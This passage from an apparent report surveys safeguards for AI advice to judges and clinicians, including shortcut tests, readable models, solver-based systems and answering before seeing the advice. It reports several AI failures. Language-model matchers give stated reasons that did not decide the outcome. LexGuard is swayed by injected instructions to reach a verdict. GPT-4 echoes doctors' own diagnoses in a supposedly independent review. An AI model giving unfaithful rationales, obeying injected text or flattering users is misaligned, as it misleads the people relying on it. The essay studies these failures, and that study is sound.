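Even a judge who catches every bad reason can still face valid legal arguments for opposite answers, as in one of Silveira's examples. A woman was opening the trunk of her parked car when another vehicle hit the car next to hers, which then hit her. Which of two insurers had to pay depended on whether she counted as an "occupant" of her car. The arbiter searched statutes, dictionaries, earlier rulings and the law of other Canadian provinces before deciding that she was not an occupant.

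Suppose the arbiter had asked an AI assistant, received a sound argument that she was not an occupant, found nothing wrong with it and signed. The arbiter might equally have found nothing wrong with a draft for the other side. The assistant's undisclosed basis for its conclusion would then have determined which insurer paid. If that basis was a shortcut, such as the order in which the insurers appeared in the file, the sound argument would have concealed an arbitrary choice.

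Silveira, drawing on work by Bruce Anderson, argues that the arbiter's search made the decision better justified, even if a quick guess would have reached the same result. When the law allows only one answer, a reason the arbiter has checked and adopted is enough, and how the assistant found it makes little difference. The search matters most in hard cases, where the law allows two answers and the arbiter also needs to see the best argument for the one not chosen.

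### Contesting the stated reason

Suppose a parole board refuses a prisoner and says his rehabilitation plan is too weak. He can contest that finding or improve the plan. If the board actually refused him because his case came late in the session, a better plan may not help him next time, and the stated reason gives him no cause to complain about the schedule. If the board relied on his record of violence in prison, its basis was sound, but he will still spend months working on the wrong problem.

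Appeals are one way to find the board's wrong refusals, and nobody knows in advance which those are. Appeals are therefore useful even if only the answer matters and a prisoner who was rightly refused has nothing to gain from one. But an appeal against a reason that played no part in the decision is a poor way to find a wrong refusal. The prisoner could prove that his plan was excellent, and a board that had never relied on the plan could refuse him again.

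## Which safeguards reduce the harm?

Several safeguards help, but each deals with only one fault. Some expose an unsound basis for the advice, some tie the rationale to the decision, and some make users slower to accept wrong advice. Almost all the evidence comes from software tests and simulated cases, so it is much less clear how well the safeguards work for clinicians and judges in practice.

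| Fault | Safeguards | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The basis is unsound | Tests at other hospitals or courts, and on cases where the suspected shortcut points to the wrong answer | A tool that reads the lung correctly can still display a heat map of the shoulder |
| The rationale is unfaithful | Models simple enough to read, and systems that compute the decision from stated conditions | A faithful rationale can report a shortcut that the user doesn't notice |
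| The user trusts too readily | Explanations that are quick to check, a first judgement before the advice, or no rationale | A careful user who confirms the answer still can't see that it depended on a shortcut |

### Tests in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut works less well there, so it could miss a network that recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. A more direct test uses cases in which the suspected shortcut would give the wrong answer.

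Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. The scanner's text mark appears on 400 of the 500 images with pneumonia and on 100 of the 500 without. One tool looks only for the mark. Another reads the lung and is right 80% of the time, with or without the mark.

| Images | Number | Right answers from the mark | Right answers from the lung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
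| Mark and disease agree | 800 | 800 | 640 |
| Mark and disease disagree | 200 | 0 | 160 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

The tools have the same overall accuracy but differ completely on the 200 images in the second row. Steging and colleagues' dedicated test sets for the welfare benefit worked on a similar principle. Real tools probably mix good and bad cues, so the gap would be smaller and harder to measure. With 200 images, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

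The main difficulty is finding such cases, which may be rare. Researchers can instead make them by editing a case, such as by erasing the mark or cropping out the ink beside a mole. Both methods require someone to suspect the cue first.

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on legal cases with two kinds of edit. Some edits should change the outcome, such as making an intentional act negligent or adding facts that amount to self-defence. Others should not, such as changing the defendant's gender, rewording the facts or mentioning a similar statute that doesn't apply. A test needs both kinds, because a model that never changed its answer would pass every edit of the second kind. One measure for the first kind counts any change as a success, so an unstable model could score well on it. The paper therefore also measures whether the statutes the model gives after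 the edit are correct.

Testing a risk score at another court is harder, because nobody learns how detained defendants would have behaved on release.

Developers can run all these tests before any clinician or judge relies on the tool, and they may retrain it if it fails. Training on better-chosen cases improved Steging's networks, and training on forward reasoning improved the legal models in *JPO*. But a tool that passes can still give an unfaithful rationale, because none of these tests checks the rationale it displays.

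### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who co-wrote the studies of COMPAS described earlier, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should not rely on black-box models that are explained after the fact. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. Otherwise, it must be wrong about some cases, and users have to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the model. Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a points score or a short list of rules. Rudin and colleagues found that three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest in Broward County about as accurately as COMPAS.

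People disagree about how much accuracy readable models lose. Rudin holds that they usually lose little when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age or a patient's blood tests. A readable model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to records from a 1990s pneumonia project was about as accurate as the less readable methods they compared it with, although the project's own neural networks had clearly outperformed logistic regression.

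Readable rules are harder to apply to images, because a single pixel means little on its own. A rule could treat a shadow in the lower lung as a sign of pneumonia, but something still has to detect the shadow, and a neural network that does so could use a shortcut.

When a readable tool is less accurate than a black box, patients bear the extra errors. If the readable tool is right 93% of the time and the black box 95%, the readable one makes 20 more errors per 1,000 cases. A hospital might accept this in return for being able to see the tool's faults, but only if someone looks for them. The rule that rated asthma patients as low risk was readable, but it was still dangerous until researchers noticed it.

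Users may get little direct benefit from readable models. *In Search of Verifiability* cites two studies in which people did not make significantly better decisions with readable models than with post-hoc explanations. The benefit may therefore come mainly from developers and auditors who inspect the model before anyone uses it.

Some judges already use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool whose calculation they can read. The Wisconsin trial compared rulings made with and without its score, so it doesn't show whether being able to read the calculation helped judges.

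### Decisions computed from stated conditions

A language model can't be read like a points score, but developers can take the final decision away from it. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the trial's entry rules into separate conditions, such as a minimum age or a diagnosis.
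2. A language model looks for each condition in the patient's record. If the record is silent, a written policy may supply a default value. Otherwise, the condition stays open.
3. A solver calculates whether all the conditions can hold together. If they can, the patient is eligible. The solver also finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision.
4. A language model puts the result into words but can't change the decision.

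Suppose a trial accepts only patients with stage IV cancer, and a patient has stage II. The solver rejects the patient and identifies the stage as the fact that would have to change. In the formal version of the case, changing the facts the solver identifies always reverses its decision.

Systems that leave the decision to a language model have no such guarantee. The researchers tested several of these "matchers" by editing the records of rejected patients so that none of the matcher's stated reasons applied, then running the matcher again. One matcher, for example, rejected a ten-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea and gave his age as the reason, although the trial's criteria did not mention age. If it still rejected him after the researchers changed his age to an adult's, something other than his age would have been enough for the rejection.

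This test removes all the stated grounds at once, so it avoids much of the redundancy problem in Bolla and colleagues' test, which removed one finding at a time. A separate language model discarded edits that did not work or that created new grounds for rejection. A clinician then checked a sample of the remaining edits, and the researchers used those checks to adjust the results.

| System | Decision changed | After the clinician's check (95% interval) |
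| --- | --- | --- |
| VERDICT | 84.3% | 80.9% (56% to 95%) |
| Step-by-step matcher, GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 72.7% (65% to 82%) |
| TrialGPT | 61.1% | 55.3% (41% to 61%) |
| Step-by-step matcher, GPT-5 | 59.5% | 67.3% (56% to 84%) |
| LLMMatch, asked to list the changes needed | 57.7% | 55.8% (44% to 67%) |
| LLMMatch | 48.9% | 51.4% (40% to 68%) |
| ZSPM | 26.6% | 24.1% (17% to 30%) |

Most of the language-model matchers changed their decision in only 48.9% to 65.0% of the validated cases, and ZSPM did so in 26.6%. When a matcher kept its decision, the stated grounds were at best incomplete; for example, it might have given one real ground and omitted another. Asking LLMMatch to list everything that would have to change helped only a little.

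VERDICT's lead is less certain than the middle column suggests. The clinician accepted 7 of the 15 edits sampled for VERDICT, compared with 14 of 18 for LLMMatch, and VERDICT's adjusted interval overlaps with those of several other matchers. The stronger argument for VERDICT is that its design guarantees the link between conditions and decision, although the guarantee doesn't cover the language models that produce the conditions and the facts.

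VERDICT's first unchecked assumption is that the trial's rules have been translated correctly. Another language model audited 348 translated criteria and rated 94.3% fully correct. Some of the errors involved negation or how conditions were combined. The researchers also found incomplete number ranges in at least four trials, such as "aged 18 to 65" translated as "at least 18". Translation errors changed 10 of 363 decisions in one of the two benchmarks.

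VERDICT also relies on a language model to read the patient's record correctly. If the model misses a diagnosis, the solver will reason correctly from a false premise. The model could also take a shortcut, such as inferring from an irrelevant phrase that a patient's condition is stable. The rationale would then cite the patient's stability, and the clinician would not see the phrase that led to it.

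VERDICT disagreed with the benchmark in 59 of the 363 cases, and 31 of these disagreements came from how it filled gaps in the record. In another case, it classified a 65-year-old man with a blood clot in his lung as eligible, matching the benchmark, because he was over 18 and nothing in his record ruled him out. Its rationale marked all the other criteria as still needing confirmation, so a clinician could see how little evidence supported the answer.

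Default values can also be unfair. A policy that treats missing information as a reason to reject patients will exclude more patients with sparse records. The researchers point out that nobody reviews the patients the system never puts forward.

With GPT-4.1, VERDICT was slightly more accurate than the best language-model matcher, with an F1 score of 0.900 compared with 0.884. It needs about three model calls per case, while the other matchers need one or two. The larger limitation is that it needs written conditions, which clinical trials have but many diagnoses don't.

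No clinicians used VERDICT at work in these tests. The patient records were synthetic, and the clinicians who reviewed the results were co-authors. The researchers also warn that a formal derivation can look like proof and discourage people from checking the facts it relies on.

Chen and colleagues apply a similar design to law. Their system, LexGuard, starts with statutes that language models have translated into formal conditions. Two language models, one acting as prosecutor and the other as defence lawyer, read the case and propose relevant facts and statutes. A solver then discards any statute whose conditions the facts don't meet.

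LexGuard did better on Chinese criminal cases than GPT-5.2, the model it is built on. When an edit should have changed the applicable statutes, LexGuard scored 0.77 for identifying the new ones correctly, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.2 alone. In cases involving easily confused offences, such as theft and fraud, it identified exactly the right statutes 88.7% of the time, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.2 alone.

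LexGuard was much less effective against misleading additions, such as emotional appeals or instructions to reach a certain verdict. These succeeded 49.9% of the time against LexGuard and 56.3% of the time against GPT-5.2 alone. A solver can reject a statute whose conditions are not met, but it can't detect when misleading text has distorted the facts it receives.

LexGuard costs about eight cents and takes just under two minutes per case. It covers only statutes, not case law, and can't fully represent deliberately vague rules. The experiments used datasets of cases, so they don't show how LexGuard would affect judges' rulings.

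### Explanations that are quick to check

Even a system with a sound basis and a faithful rationale will sometimes be wrong, and experience alone doesn't ensure that users will catch the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

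An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to the AI's reasoning to help someone check its answer. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of an AI that says a maze has a way out and draws the path. Following the path is much faster than solving the maze, and a path that reaches the exit is valid however the AI found it.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests of AI explanations. In five of them, the explanations let people check the AI's answer, and a person and an AI together did better than either alone. These five involved mazes, trivia and other questions with definite answers. In the other 24, which included tests on pretrial detention, reoffending and the treatment of sepsis, the explanations did not let people check the answer, and none showed that explanations made the combination better than either alone.

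This split is neater than the evidence justifies, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were published. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites more direct evidence from five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people are also more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to check.

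An AI legal assistant could make its advice easier to check by linking each claim to the exact paragraph of a ruling, and a medical one could link to the relevant blood test. Users would still need time to follow the links. A judge could use a link to confirm that a defendant missed two court dates, but no link can confirm a prediction that the defendant will miss the next one.

Checking also does not correct an unsound basis for the advice, as in the hospital example. Fok and Weld argue that the faithfulness of an explanation is largely irrelevant to whether people make better decisions in individual cases. They accept, however, that faithful explanations may help developers find faults or predict whether a system will work elsewhere.

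Showing more of how a system reached its answer doesn't necessarily make the answer easier to check. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined assessments of the car's photos and its specifications. Some participants saw the two assessments separately. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When people saw the assessments agree, they followed the advice more often, even when it was wrong. Seeing them disagree did not change people's decisions.

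### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another safeguard is to have users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people recruited online, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photo of a meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others were given one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice.

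| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI, and their overall results did not improve significantly. A 19-point gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, so people probably did about five points worse on the questions the AI got right. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

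People found the forcing designs more complex. On the full task, including the choice of replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking did significantly better with them when the AI was wrong. *AI Watchdog* cites a later study of 373 participants making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways for doctors to use a customised version of GPT-4. Seventy US physicians worked on written cases based on real patients. One group could use the AI from the start, while the other answered first and then consulted it. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group scored 8.9 points higher.

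These results don't show which approach is safer when the AI is wrong. GPT-4 scored 87% on its own, so doctors who followed it would usually have benefited. The study also did not report results separately for wrong advice. In the dermatology study, doctors given written explanations deferred less when they diagnosed first, but they were not significantly more accurate.

Everett and colleagues also found a problem with having the second group's doctors paste their own answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but its output included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. For the group that used the AI from the start, its output matched a doctor's three diagnoses in 3% of cases. The AI could therefore repeat a doctor's mistake in what looked like an independent second opinion.

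A hospital could avoid this by recording the doctor's first answer without showing it to the AI. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording the clinician's and the model's judgements separately before either sees the other's, but presents this as an idea to test.

Answering first added an average of 57 seconds to cases that took about ten minutes, although the difference was not statistically significant. An expert quoted in the Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate such delays better than consumers do.

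Judges could write down a provisional ruling before they open an AI assistant. This would also record what they thought before seeing the AI's answer, which is missing from JudgeGPT's chat logs. None of these experiments tested this safeguard with judges. In Pakistan, targeted training shifted judges towards using JudgeGPT to improve existing text, but the trial did not measure whether this made them better at rejecting wrong advice.

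### Giving no rationale

The simplest way to avoid an unfaithful rationale is to show only the AI's prediction. Clinicians in the dermatology study did best with the prediction alone, though not by a clear margin. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance but adding explanations did not improve it further. Participants in their own study made better decisions with explanations, so the effect of explanations may depend on the task.

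Users can trust the tool too much even when it gives no rationale, as laypeople in the dermatology study did. Hiding the rationale also removes a chance to notice that the tool is relying on a shortcut. A hospital could reduce that loss by reserving heat maps for auditors, who can compare hundreds of cases, and showing doctors only the recommendation and the tool's tested error rate.

An assistant that recommended verdicts without reasons would be harder to use in court, because a judge usually has to give reasons for a ruling. The judge would have to find some, and a judge who had already accepted the verdict might look only for arguments that supported it. The published reasons would then be the judge's own, but they would not be what decided the case.
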